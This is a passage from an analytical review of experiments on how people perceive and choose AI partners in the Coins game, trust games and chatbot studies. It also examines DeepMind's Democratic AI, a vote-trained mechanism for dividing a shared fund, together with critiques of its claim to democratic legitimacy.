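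The team recruited 501 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and divided them among three studies. In Study 1, 101 people each played 12 one-minute games, three with each agent. They earned 10 cents per point, and their average bonus of $7.43 works out to about 6 points per game. During play, the screen showed the last three coins either player had collected but no running total, so people had to judge their partner mostly by watching it play.

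After each game, participants answered questions such as "How warm was your co-player from that round?" on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers for "warm" and "well-intentioned" to measure warmth, and those for "competent" and "intelligent" to measure competence. After every second game, participants also said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. By the end, each person had compared all six possible pairs of partners.

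Study 2 repeated this with 99 people and different payoffs. In Study 3, 301 people met only one agent each. The average ratings below are on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of prosocial agents | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Warmth of selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Competence of steady agents | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |
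| Competence of trembling agents | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Both settings worked as intended, and all of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the effect on warmth was much larger than the effect on competence. Replacing half of an agent's actions with random ones lowered its competence rating by only half a point in the first two studies, perhaps because people find it hard to tell a clumsy partner from an aimless one after a minute of play. People's repeated ratings of the same agent were also less consistent for competence than for warmth.

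At the end, participants described their partners in their own words. Some felt guilty about how they had treated the prosocial agents. One remembered a partner as "too nice" and tried not to take many points from it. Another admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and felt "kind of bad" about it. The selfish agents made people angry. One participant wrote, "Almost felt like he was taunting me." Another, who felt "anger and hatred" and wanted to delete the character's code, understood the social dilemma and blamed the agent for not cooperating: "we both could have benefited by collecting our own colors".

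McKee and colleagues present these comments as anecdotes and do not count how many people felt guilty. Still, some people applied moral standards to a coloured square, and to their own treatment of it, without being asked about guilt. Players in Overcooked have fewer occasions for this because neither cook can gain at the other's expense.

### Do impressions predict preferences?

Participants in Studies 1 and 2 preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the trembling one.

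People may simply prefer whichever partner helps them score more points. To test this, McKee and colleagues compared three statistical models that predicted preferences from different information. The first used the points the participant had scored with each partner, the second used which agents the partners were, and the third used the participant's ratings of warmth and competence. The table gives each model's explained variance, R², which is 0 if the model's information is useless for prediction and 1 if the model predicts perfectly.

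| Information used to predict preference | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
| Which agents they played with | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |

The ratings predicted best in all three studies. They also did best on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises models for using more predictors, so their advantage doesn't come merely from using two ratings instead of one score. The columns aren't directly comparable, because Study 3 predicted a yes-or-no choice and needed a different version of R².

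The ratings even did better than knowing which agents the participant had met. Two people who play with the same agent can have different experiences, because the coins fall differently and each person plays differently, and they can interpret the same behaviour differently. The ratings reflect some of these differences.

The models express the influence of each rating as an odds ratio, which is the number by which the odds of an event are multiplied when a predictor rises by one unit. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 50 per cent gives odds of 1 and 75 per cent gives odds of 3. An odds ratio above 1 means that the event becomes more likely as the predictor rises, and one below 1 means that it becomes less likely.

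For warmth, the odds ratio was 2.23 in Study 1 and 2.63 in Study 2. The model placed preferences on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer partner B) to 1 (strongly prefer partner A), with 0.5 for no preference. If someone who is otherwise neutral rates A one point warmer than B, the odds in Study 1 rise from 1 to 2.23, and the predicted preference rises from 0.5 to 0.69, about three-quarters of the way from "no preference" to "prefer A" (0.75).

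The odds ratio of 1.12 for score in Study 1 is for a single point in the game, and two partners could easily differ by 10 points. McKee and colleagues also put all the predictors in one model and measured each in standard deviations (a typical amount of variation), which allows a fairer comparison. In that model, the odds ratios were 3.02 for warmth and 2.13 for score in Study 1, and 5.56 for warmth and 1.50 for score in Study 2. People therefore cared about points as well as warmth, especially in Study 1.

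The new payoffs may explain why score predicted so much less in Study 2. The researchers added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. A player now received 3 points for any coin, and the partner received 2 if the coin was the collector's colour and 0 if it was not. The dilemma is unchanged, as the last column of the earlier table shows, but each collected coin now gives both players 2 more points than before. A participant's total therefore depends heavily on how many coins happened to appear and is a weaker measure of how the partner behaved.

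### Playing another round, or playing alone

Study 3 measured revealed preferences instead of stated ones. Each person played one game with a randomly chosen agent, rated that agent, and then learned that there would be another paid game. They could choose to play it with the same agent or alone, and the software implemented their choice.

Biologists and economists call this partner choice. McKee and colleagues see it as a stand-in for the decision to adopt or avoid an AI system, and note that it also gives participants some control over whom they deal with.

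The choice between playing alone and playing with a partner would have made less sense under the original payoffs. A partner in that version can only compete for coins and take points away, so anyone who wanted money should have played alone. Under the new payoffs, a partner that collects its own colour also earns the participant 2 points per coin. Playing alone removes the competition but also these extra points, so neither option is obviously more profitable.

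Each additional point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing to play with the agent again by 2.10. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of playing again, one more point would mean a chance of about 68 per cent, and two more points about 82 per cent. Prosocial agents were rated on average 1.35 points warmer than selfish ones, which corresponds to odds about 2.7 times as high. Score had a smaller effect. In a model with all three predictors, the odds ratio for one standard deviation was 2.27 for warmth and 1.47 for score.

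People do therefore seem to act on their impressions, at least when the choice is quick and little money is at stake. The average bonus in Study 3 was $1.25 for two games, so about 60 cents depended on the decision, and the commitment lasted one minute. Money may well matter more in a longer or better-paid game. But warmth was the stronger predictor both when people answered a questionnaire and when they chose, so their stated preferences were also reflected in their behavior.

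### Why would anyone prefer a less competent partner?

McKee and colleagues expected people to prefer partners who were both warm and competent, as they generally do with other people. But when two partners seemed equally warm, participants tended to prefer the one that seemed less competent. Each extra point of perceived competence lowered the odds that a participant preferred that partner by about a fifth (the odds ratio was 0.78 in Study 1 and 0.81 in Study 2). This effect was much smaller than that of warmth.

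In Study 3, competence had no significant effect on the choice (p = 0.88). According to the paper's main text, competence became a significant predictor once score was included in the model, but the appendix gives p = 0.44, so the main text is probably wrong. The null result does not contradict the earlier results. Study 3 could have missed an effect of this size because it collected one yes-or-no answer from each of 301 people, whereas each earlier study collected about 600 graded comparisons. Its participants also had no second partner to compare with the first.

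The obvious explanation is that a skilled selfish partner takes more of your coins. Competence in this theory means the ability to achieve one's own goals, so if a partner's goals include taking your coins, you are better off with a less competent one. The preference for the trembling selfish agent over the steady one fits this explanation well. The original payoffs also fit, because under them a partner's skill is at best harmless to you. Even a prosocial partner gives you nothing by collecting its own coins quickly, and if it is slow, it leaves more of them for you to take.

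Two results suggest that lost points do not fully explain why people disliked competent partners. First, the effect remained when the statistical model accounted for participants' scores, with an odds ratio of 0.85 per standard deviation of perceived competence in Study 1 (p = 0.012) and 0.80 in Study 2 (p < 0.001). Second, the effect barely changed in Study 2, where a skilled prosocial partner earned the participant 2 points with every coin of its own colour. If lost points were the full explanation, the effect should have been noticeably weaker there.

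Another possibility is that the apparent dislike of competence is partly a dislike of selfishness. Participants rated the selfish agents, which did collect more coins, as more competent than the prosocial ones (2.42 to 2.10 in Study 1 and 2.35 to 2.09 in Study 2). If the warmth ratings missed some of what people disliked about selfish partners, some of that dislike would appear in the statistical model as an effect of competence. In Study 3, the selfish agents were not rated significantly more competent (p = 0.05), and the effect of competence was absent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, also suggest that participants in Coins may have associated selfishness with competence.

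An older experiment supports the idea that people mistake selfish success for skill. In *Can't Do or Won't Do?*, Kulms, Mattar and Kopp (2016) had 77 people play a puzzle game in which a person and an agent took turns placing blocks. One kind of block was harder to place but earned twice as many points for whoever placed it. Completed rows earned both players a bonus. The person recommended a block, and the agent either accepted it or took the other one. One agent placed its blocks at random, ignored the person's advice and always took the more valuable block. Participants rated it nearly as competent as the agents that played well, but they did not trust it. They seem to have assumed that it knew what it was doing and was acting in its own interest.

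Competence ratings in Coins may therefore combine judgments of how well the partner moves and how much it gets for itself. Participants' written descriptions give some further reason to doubt that they disliked skill itself, since people in Studies 2 and 3 wrote slightly more positively about partners they considered more competent. This evidence is weak, because a program scored the texts by their positive and negative words, and words for competence, such as "smart", are usually positive.

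Comparing only the two prosocial agents would help to explain why people prefer a clumsy partner. If they still do when neither agent is trying to take their coins, selfishness cannot be the reason. The published models estimate a single effect of competence across all four agents and do not test whether it depends on how warm the partner seems. McKee and colleagues say that the reasons for the effect and its robustness need further research.

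### Cause or summary?

The Coins study does not establish that perceived warmth makes people stay with a partner. Study 3 randomly assigned each participant an agent, so the agent's social value orientation did cause differences in how warm it seemed and in what people chose. But the study did not randomize the impressions themselves. Someone who has just lost several coins may rate the agent as cold and decide to play alone, and the lost coins could directly cause both responses.

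The design also helped the ratings predict preferences and choices better than the score did. Participants rated partners right before stating a preference or choosing, and asking whether a partner is "well-intentioned" is close to asking whether they liked it. They never saw a running total of their points. The rating questions may also have influenced the choice, since someone who had just called a partner cold might feel inconsistent asking to play with it again. A group that chose without rating anyone would have revealed such an effect.

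To find out whether an impression causes a choice, researchers have to vary the impression and keep everything else the same. Samson and Zaleskiewicz did this by randomly assigning each participant a description of the other player to read before play began. The description said that the player was either a human or an AI agent, and either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. It also rated the player's skill as either 1 or 10 out of 10. The 400 participants were representative of the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

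They then played one round of a trust game. The participant started with 10 tokens, each worth a penny, and decided how many to send to the other player. The experimenter tripled the tokens sent, and the other player decided how many to return. A participant who sent all 10 could end up with far more than they started with, or with nothing, so the number of tokens sent measured trust with money at stake.

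Participants sent an average of 6.31 tokens to players described as warm and 4.16 to those described as cold. Competence made a smaller difference, with 5.56 tokens sent to competent players and 4.89 to incompetent ones. The researchers had predicted that competence would matter more than warmth when the other player was an AI agent, but warmth mattered more. Participants trusted warm humans and warm AI agents about equally, sending them 6.31 and 6.32 tokens, but they sent 4.85 tokens to cold humans and only 3.47 to cold AI agents.

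The information was assigned at random and came first, so it must have caused the difference in trust. It is less clear that friendliness was the cause. People who are told that the other player wants what is best for them have good reason to expect their money back, while a high skill rating is little evidence of whether the player will share. The descriptions therefore gave warmth an advantage over competence. Participants also decided without seeing the other player do anything. An experiment could combine the two designs by giving people different descriptions of the same agent and then letting them play with it. This could determine how long a description matters once people have seen the agent's behaviour.

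### Language models as partners

The agents in Coins could only move, but most people now encounter AI as language models, which converse and can be made to sound friendly. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* examined impressions of these models in three studies and found that people perceive both qualities in them. Which quality matters more seems to depend on what the partner is for.

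Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found almost the reverse of the Coins result. They instructed a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and likewise for competence. In this part of the study, 58 people, mostly young adults, talked with all nine combinations about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and rated each on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth had a larger effect than competence on how human the chatbot seemed, and the effect of competence was not significant.

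The difference makes sense if people value competence in a partner that is working for them. A chatbot explaining biology isn't competing with the user, who talks to it for its knowledge. In Coins, the partner can use its skill against you, so its intentions matter more. The trust game is closer to Coins, because the other player can keep your money. *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, by Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, also reports that both warmth and competence predict how receptive people are to an AI teammate, which would normally share their goal.

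Part of the contrast may arise because a chatbot instructed to be minimally competent is nearly useless, whereas a trembling agent in Coins still carries out half of its intended moves. Most of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium competence, and going from medium to maximal added only about 0.3 points. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no significant difference. Participants also only rated the chatbots, and did not have to decide whether to rely on an answer or keep using the same chatbot.

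Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied partner choice with language models. In three experiments with 975 participants, they formed small societies of people and bots in which players communicated before choosing whom to play with. Participants chose between a human and an artificial partner, a harder test for the machine than the choice in Coins between an agent and nobody. They learned to prefer the trustworthy bots. Study 3 of Coins, by contrast, had people choose after a single minute of play, so it measured a first impression, which people have time to correct when they keep dealing with a partner.

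## Can an AI-designed rule for sharing money win people's votes?

People usually cannot opt out of a rule they dislike, as they often can with an artificial partner, but they may be able to vote on it. The investment game of Koster and colleagues ends with the players voting for one of two referees. The team wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could find a rule for dividing the project's proceeds that would win more votes than rules from political philosophy. They named the method Democratic AI.

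### Three ways to divide a fund

In these experiments, the software picked one player at random to receive 10 coins every round. The other three players all received the same amount, fixed for the whole game at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins a round, so most groups were unequal. When those three received 2 coins each, the group's starting Gini coefficient was 0.38, which Koster and colleagues compare to that of present-day Russia.

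The team took three rules from the philosophical debate about distributive justice. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally, whatever each player gave. The libertarian rule, which the team links to the philosopher Robert Nozick, gives each player back 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they gave, following Ronald Dworkin's idea that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for the advantages they started with.

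Suppose the three poorer players each give all 4 of their coins, while the rich player gives 5 of 10. The project receives 17 coins and grows to 27.2. The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone 6.8. The libertarian rule pays the rich player 8 (1.6 × 5) and each of the others 6.4 (1.6 × 4). The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they gave. The rich player gave half and the others gave everything, so the fractions add up to 3.5. Dividing 27.2 by 3.5 gives about 7.8, so each poorer player gets 7.8 and the rich player gets half that, 3.9.

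The table adds the coins the rich player keeps and shows what happens if that player gives nothing or everything instead. Each cell lists what the rich player ends the round with, then what each poorer player ends with.

| Rich player gives | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 and 4.8 | 10.0 and 6.4 | 10.0 and 6.4 |
| 5 | 11.8 and 6.8 | 13.0 and 6.4 | 8.9 and 7.8 |
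| 10 | 8.8 and 8.8 | 16.0 and 6.4 | 8.8 and 8.8 |

Under the libertarian rule, the rich player gains by giving, but the others do not benefit and the gap between them widens. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a rich player who gives nothing ends with 10 coins, and giving any amount leaves them with less. A coin is a tenth of the rich player's endowment but a quarter of a poorer player's, so contributing it entitles the rich player to a much smaller share of the fund. The poorer players gain by giving, since one who kept all 4 coins in the round above would end with 4 instead of 7.8. But they also depend on the rich player, whose full contribution would raise their income from 6.4 to 8.8.

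A rich player who works this out would stop giving, but real rich players responded less sharply. In the first experiment, with 756 people, rich players' contributions under the liberal egalitarian rule stayed about the same over ten rounds when the others had 2 or 4 coins, while the poorer players quickly learned to give more. Rich players also gave less under this rule when the others were poorer. A popular rule therefore has to avoid free-riding by everyone, a very unequal outcome, and leaving a rich player with no reason to contribute.

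### Choosing the strongest rival

The three rules are special cases of one formula with two settings, *w* and *v*. The setting *w* determines how much a player's own giving counts compared with other people's, and *v* determines whether the rule measures giving in coins or as a fraction of endowment.

payout = *v* × relative part + (1 − *v*) × absolute part

absolute part = 1.6 × [*w* × own coins + (1 − *w*) × others' average coins]

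relative part = 1.6 × (*C*/*P*) × [*w* × own fraction + (1 − *w*) × others' average fraction]

Here *C* is the total number of coins given and *P* is the sum of the four fractions. Setting *w* to 1 and *v* to 0 gives the libertarian rule, and setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule. If *w* is a quarter, everyone's giving counts equally and the result is an equal split for any value of *v*. Koster and colleagues call this family of rules the "ideological manifold".

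The team ran a tournament in which rules from this family competed in pairs for the votes of virtual players. An earlier version of the article, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), gives the details in its supplement. The team estimated each result from 4,096 simulated games and found no cycles, in which one rule beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Liberal egalitarianism won, but it beat the libertarian rule by only about 53 per cent of the votes to 47. The team then used liberal egalitarianism as the opponent in training and as one of the rivals in the test with people.

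When all four players have 10 coins, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, which affects how the votes should be interpreted. In that case, *C*/*P* is always 10, so a player who gives *c* coins receives 1.6 × 10 × *c*/10, or 1.6*c*.

### Training on a formula for votes

The network that learned to divide the fund is small and has no memory of earlier rounds, so it cannot reduce a player's share for past free-riding. In each round it receives three numbers for each of the four players (endowment, contribution, and contribution as a fraction of endowment) and outputs four shares that add up to 1. It is a graph network, which represents the players as points joined by lines and applies the same calculations to every point and every line. If two players swap seats, their shares swap too, so the network cannot learn a rule such as "never pay player 2".

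For each update of the network's weights, virtual players played 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian one. The program paired the games and calculated how each of the four players in a pair would vote, giving 2,048 votes per update. It then changed the weights to increase the expected number of votes for the network. Most of the game is ordinary arithmetic, so the program could calculate directly how a small change in the weights would affect payouts and votes. This calculation does not work for contributions, which are made in whole coins, so the program estimated how the change would affect the probability of each contribution.

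None of these votes came from a person. In pilot studies, the team had found that the best predictor of a vote was the player's relative payout, meaning the coins received from the fund divided by the player's endowment. They built this into a formula. If *R* is the sum of a player's relative payouts over ten rounds, the probability of voting for mechanism A over mechanism B is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

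This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. The probability is 50 per cent when there is no difference and 80 per cent when the difference is 1. A difference of 1 means 10 more coins from the fund over the whole game for a player with 10 coins, but only 4 more for a player with 4. Poorer players' votes therefore take fewer coins to win, and there are three such players, so the formula gives any vote-maximising program a strong incentive to take from the rich player. The only restraint is that a rich player who gets too little will stop paying into the fund.

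The formula also leaves out the coins that a player keeps. A rich player who gives all 10 coins and gets 8.8 back is worse off than one who gives nothing and keeps 10. But the player who gives has a relative payout of 0.88 and the one who keeps has 0, so the formula favours mechanisms that lead people to give, even when giving leaves them with fewer coins.

People's later votes give some support to the choice of relative payout, which predicted real votes in the contests with all four rivals that the team tested. Against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, however, the absolute number of coins received was a clearer predictor. Its t-statistics, which compare an estimated effect with its uncertainty, were 3.7 and 5.3, against 2.5 and 4.2 for relative payout. In those two contests, people seem to have considered the number of coins as well as fairness relative to their starting position,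 but the formula includes only relative payout.

### How people voted

Koster and colleagues named the trained policy the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. It won 66.2 per cent of people's votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. All three leads were statistically significant (p < 0.001) in a test that accounts for the four members of a group tending to vote alike because they share the same experience.

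The article gives 2,508 participants for the contests with the three philosophical rules, which is fewer than the number of votes it reports. The full table of votes in the earlier version shows that this figure counts only the people who voted in the libertarian and liberal egalitarian contests. Another 776 voted in the strict egalitarian contest, bringing the number to 3,284. Adding the 756 people from the first experiment and 736 from a later contest gives the article's total of 4,776. The same table has 24 more votes in the liberal egalitarian contest than the article does, which would lower HCRM's share there from 54.5 to 53.8 per cent.

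The results vary more across endowments than the totals suggest. The last column shows results for a second trained mechanism, discussed below.

| Coins for each poorer player | HCRM's votes against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rational-player mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
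| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10 (equal) | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |

HCRM beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came almost entirely from groups with equal endowments, where that rule is the same as the libertarian one. In the four unequal conditions, where those two rules differ, HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9 per cent) against the liberal egalitarian rule. The liberal egalitarian rule was therefore about as popular there as HCRM, which had trained on ten million simulated games to beat it.

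HCRM may even have lost the vote when inequality was greatest. Its share was 43.5 per cent when each poorer player had 2 coins. But there were only 93 groups in that condition and their members' votes are not independent, so the counts alone are not enough to show whether people preferred the older rule. Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal conditions, report a share of 47.4 per cent, and conclude that there was no reliable difference. Their test was one-tailed and could detect only whether HCRM was ahead.

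In training, with virtual players whose votes came from a formula, HCRM won between 51 and 52 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule in all five conditions. With people, its share varied far more, from 44 to 65 per cent.

The contest with the strict egalitarian rule has its own weakness. In every round under a referee, the screen first showed how an equal split would have divided the fund, then showed the division "after" the referee's action. A strict egalitarian referee changes nothing, so the two divisions were identical. Players had also just spent ten rounds under an equal split and watched contributions fall. They may have voted against a referee that appeared to do nothing, or against another ten rounds of equal splits. Koster and colleagues respond that they ran additional games with a block of libertarian rounds after the opening block, and that people still preferred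 HCRM in every condition they checked, but they do not publish those results.

### What the winning rule did

Because HCRM has no memory, its policy is simple enough to draw as a map. One axis shows the average fraction of their endowment that the poorer players gave, the other shows the fraction the rich player gave, and the colour shows the rich player's share of the fund.

The map shows that HCRM, like the liberal egalitarian rule, pays people roughly in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they give. Unlike that rule, it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. A rich player who puts in 2 coins out of 10 and a poorer player who puts in 1 out of 4 both get next to nothing back. Above about half, payouts rise steeply, and players have a strong incentive to outdo each other in giving. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study,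 describe HCRM as a mix of ideas from opposite ends of the political spectrum, since it redistributes according to people's starting position but penalizes free-riders.

Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing social dilemmas prefer mechanisms that penalise free-riding. The best test of this is HCRM's contest with the liberal egalitarian rule, because the penalty is the main difference between them. In unequal groups the votes were almost even, which gives little sign that people wanted the penalty. In equal groups the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, so their contests with HCRM can be combined. HCRM won 319 of those 504 votes (63 per cent), which suggests that people there did prefer the penalty.

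The result in equal groups is surprising at first, because everyone already profits by giving everything under the libertarian rule, and once they all do, no division of the fund can raise the group's total. HCRM could only do better by getting people to that point sooner or by dividing the money in a way they preferred before then. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that it got people there sooner. In equal groups, the agent learned to pay generous players more than 1.6 times their contribution, at the expense of those who gave less, presumably so that people who did not know the rule would discover sooner that giving is profitable.

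### Training without human behaviour

If people simply learn to earn as much as they can, a programmer can write simulated players that do the same, without recording and imitating people. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second mechanism with these rational players instead of the virtual players that imitate people.

A rational player begins with a random level of generosity, *g*, and contributes the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)) of its endowment, which is half when *g* is 0. After every round, it calculates how its earnings would change if it gave slightly more and the other players' contributions stayed the same, then adjusts *g* to earn more. Some rational players make larger adjustments than others. They all know the mechanism exactly, whereas people have to infer it from what they receive. The rational players voted by the formula that the team had derived from people, so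 this second mechanism still relied on human data about votes, but not about contributions.

In a contest with 736 new participants, 57.2 per cent preferred HCRM to the rational-player mechanism (p < 0.001). In unequal groups, the rational-player mechanism paid mainly the three poorer players, whose votes take less money to win, and gave little to the rich one. Real rich players who received little soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. The group's surplus (everyone's total earnings divided by their total endowments) was clearly lower than under HCRM.

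A plausible explanation for the failure is that a rational player responds to any gain from giving the next coin, however small, and ignores how the overall arrangement treats that player. A mechanism can then keep a simulated rich player giving by paying it very little. People may need a larger reward before they notice that giving pays, and they may also resent being singled out. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

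Koster and colleagues infer that human data may be crucial for mechanism design. The votes support this most clearly at moderate inequality, where the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins and HCRM won about two-thirds of the votes. When they had 2 or 4 coins, HCRM won only 53 per cent, even though the rational-player mechanism was hardest on the rich player in such groups. Some poorer players may have valued a larger share of a smaller fund. In equal groups, the two mechanisms behaved almost identically and the vote was a tie, so the human data gave no advantage there.

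### Amateur referees

HCRM might have succeeded because the rules it competed against were weak, as they were simple formulas from books. The team therefore tested whether human referees could do better. They recruited 61 people who had already played the game and trained each of them for 30 minutes to an hour. The referees took a quiz, divided the fund in three practice games of ten rounds with virtual players, and learned after each game how many votes they would have won. They had a shorter practice session before the real game, and they earned £2 for every vote.

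The real games used groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. Each group played ten rounds under a human referee and ten under HCRM, in varying order. Players might have preferred HCRM simply because it could divide the money instantly, so the software delayed its decisions by intervals taken from people's response times in a pilot. With the delay, HCRM took 40 seconds on average, slightly longer than the human referees' 33.

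HCRM won 62.4 per cent of the votes against the human referees (p < 0.001). The referees' payouts depended less on what players gave than HCRM's did. They were reluctant to leave the rich player with very little, and they gave poorer players too small a reward for contributing most of what they had. Unlike HCRM, the referees could see who had been free-riding for several rounds, but this advantage evidently did not make up for their weaknesses.

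Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong baseline, because they brought a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. But each referee had practised for only three full games, and each group met a different one. The vote therefore compares HCRM with an average amateur, and is weak evidence of how it would do against the best rule people could devise. A better comparison comes from the main experiment, where the liberal egalitarian rule won 48 per cent of the votes against HCRM, whereas the amateur referees won about 38 per cent in groups with the same endowments. These figures come from different samples, but they suggest that a person with a good written rule would have done better than one deciding round by round.

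### Majorities and minorities

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism that maximises votes could serve the majority at the expense of everyone else, which political theorists call the tyranny of the majority. They say the danger was smaller in their game because the minority was always the player with the most money, as it is in most societies. For other uses, they suggest adding terms to the agent's objective that protect particular groups, much as constitutions protect minorities. In DeepMind's summary of the study, they say more work is needed on how to balance the preferences of majorities and minorities.

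The rational-player mechanism shows that the danger is real, because it was trained to win votes and learned to neglect one player in four. This hurt the majority only because the neglected player had the largest endowment and could withhold it. HCRM treated the rich player better because its virtual rich players also stopped giving when they received too little. The objective did not protect the rich player as such, and a minority with nothing to withhold would have had no such leverage.

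Koster and colleagues did not test a group with three rich players and one poor one, and it is hard to predict what their method would do there. The poor player could add little to the fund, which is a reason to neglect them, but their vote would also take the smallest payout to win, since the formula measures payouts relative to endowment. The outcome would depend on details of the voting model, and the existing experiments give no reason to trust those details for such a group.

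The vote within each game gave minorities more influence than they would have in a society that adopted the most popular mechanism outright. A mechanism with three votes out of four had a 75 per cent chance of returning, so a lone dissenter still got their way a quarter of the time.

### Judging a rule without having read it

The players knew the mechanisms only from experience, and Koster and colleagues accept that explanations might have changed the votes. Psychologists have found that people often choose differently when they learn about risks from a description instead of from experience. But the team argues that some AI-designed mechanisms may be impossible to put into words, and that if one could be described, the result would probably depend on the researcher's wording.

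That reply is reasonable for complicated mechanisms, but HCRM is simple enough to explain in a sentence or two, and the libertarian rule is simpler still. Explanations could matter a great deal in equal groups. If HCRM was popular there because people learned faster under it that giving pays, telling everyone at the start that the libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin would remove much of HCRM's advantage. An experiment could test this by explaining both rules to half of the groups.

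Explaining HCRM to players could also make it less popular. A player who gives 1 coin out of 4 and receives almost nothing may blame other people's low contributions. The same player may object after reading that the rule withholds nearly everything from anyone who gives less than half. But knowing the threshold would let people avoid the penalty from the first round.

After voting, the players answered seven questions about the two referees. They rated HCRM as more "transparent or predictable" than both the rational-player mechanism and the strict egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues find the second result odd, since no rule is easier to predict than an equal split. The players may have been rating how much they liked a referee rather than how well they understood it.

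### Voting without discussion

The best-known published criticism of the study is about its name. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) write that Democratic AI is essentially "experimental economics coupled with machine learning", and that finding the most popular policy is only a small part of democracy. They compare it with three accounts of democracy from political theory. Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders, who then have to govern and make strategic decisions. Robert Dahl emphasised organised groups that press their members' interests. Deliberative democrats, who build on Jürgen Habermas, want citizens to exchange arguments until the better one prevails.

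The third account poses the hardest problem for the method. People may change their minds when they deliberate, and Sætra and colleagues argue that an algorithm that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for this. In the investment game, a rich player might have persuaded the others that a milder rule would leave everyone with more, or a poorer player might have persuaded the rich one that equal sacrifice deserves equal reward. The players had no chance to make such arguments, and the voting formula treats a player's preference as a fixed response to payouts.

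Part of this criticism would apply to any laboratory experiment that ends with a vote, since a half-hour game can't reasonably be expected to include political parties. But the name "Democratic AI" still matters, because readers who don't know the details may believe that the system has the authority of a democratic decision. Three years later, Tacchetti and colleagues cited the critics and accepted the substance of their objection. They wrote that training AI systems on votes gives only a limited version of democracy that overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership, and they hoped that language models might help people reach agreement through discussion.

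Some of the same DeepMind researchers have worked on a system of this kind, the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. It uses language models to draft statements that a group of people with different views might all accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* examines the system using the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, in which broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality tend to conflict. A large public can vote but cannot easily hold a discussion, and moving the discussion to a small panel leaves most people out. The essay considers whether AI mediation could ease the conflict by letting many more people deliberate and giving their views a fair hearing. This responds to the objection more directly than a better voting formula would, since people can react to one another's reasons. But agreeing on a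 statement is different from living under a rule that divides money, and neither line of research has yet answered the other's questions. Groups could, for instance, discuss two referees with an AI mediator before voting, and researchers could then see whether HCRM still wins more votes.

Researchers also disagree about where such systems belong. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. *AI and democratic publics* argues that deliberation theorists, like the technocrats who would leave policy to experts, imagine a rational, well-educated citizen who reasons coolly about the public interest, and that both groups leave out the conflict of ordinary politics. Sætra and colleagues make a related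 point, drawing on Chantal Mouffe's view that some political conflicts cannot and should not end in agreement. If she is right, adding discussion to Democratic AI would not satisfy all of its critics.

### Popular and legitimate

A rule can be popular without being legitimate, that is, without having a rightful claim to people's obedience. Players in this study voted mostly for personal gain. Of the seven questions they answered, "Which referee will lead to you individually doing better?" was by far the strongest predictor of how they had voted. Their answers about fairness and collaboration were much weaker predictors. If three people vote for a rule because they earn more under it, their votes give the fourth no new reason to think it is just.

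Koster and colleagues argue that if a system learns from votes, AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, don't have to choose its goal. They don't have to decide how much equality is worth compared with total earnings. But they still chose the voters, who were crowdsourcing workers in two countries, and decided to count every vote equally. They also chose the rival that HCRM had to beat in training and the range of inequality, and HCRM's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on that range. A follow-up method, HCMD-zero, doesn't need a hand-picked rival, but researchers still make the other choices.

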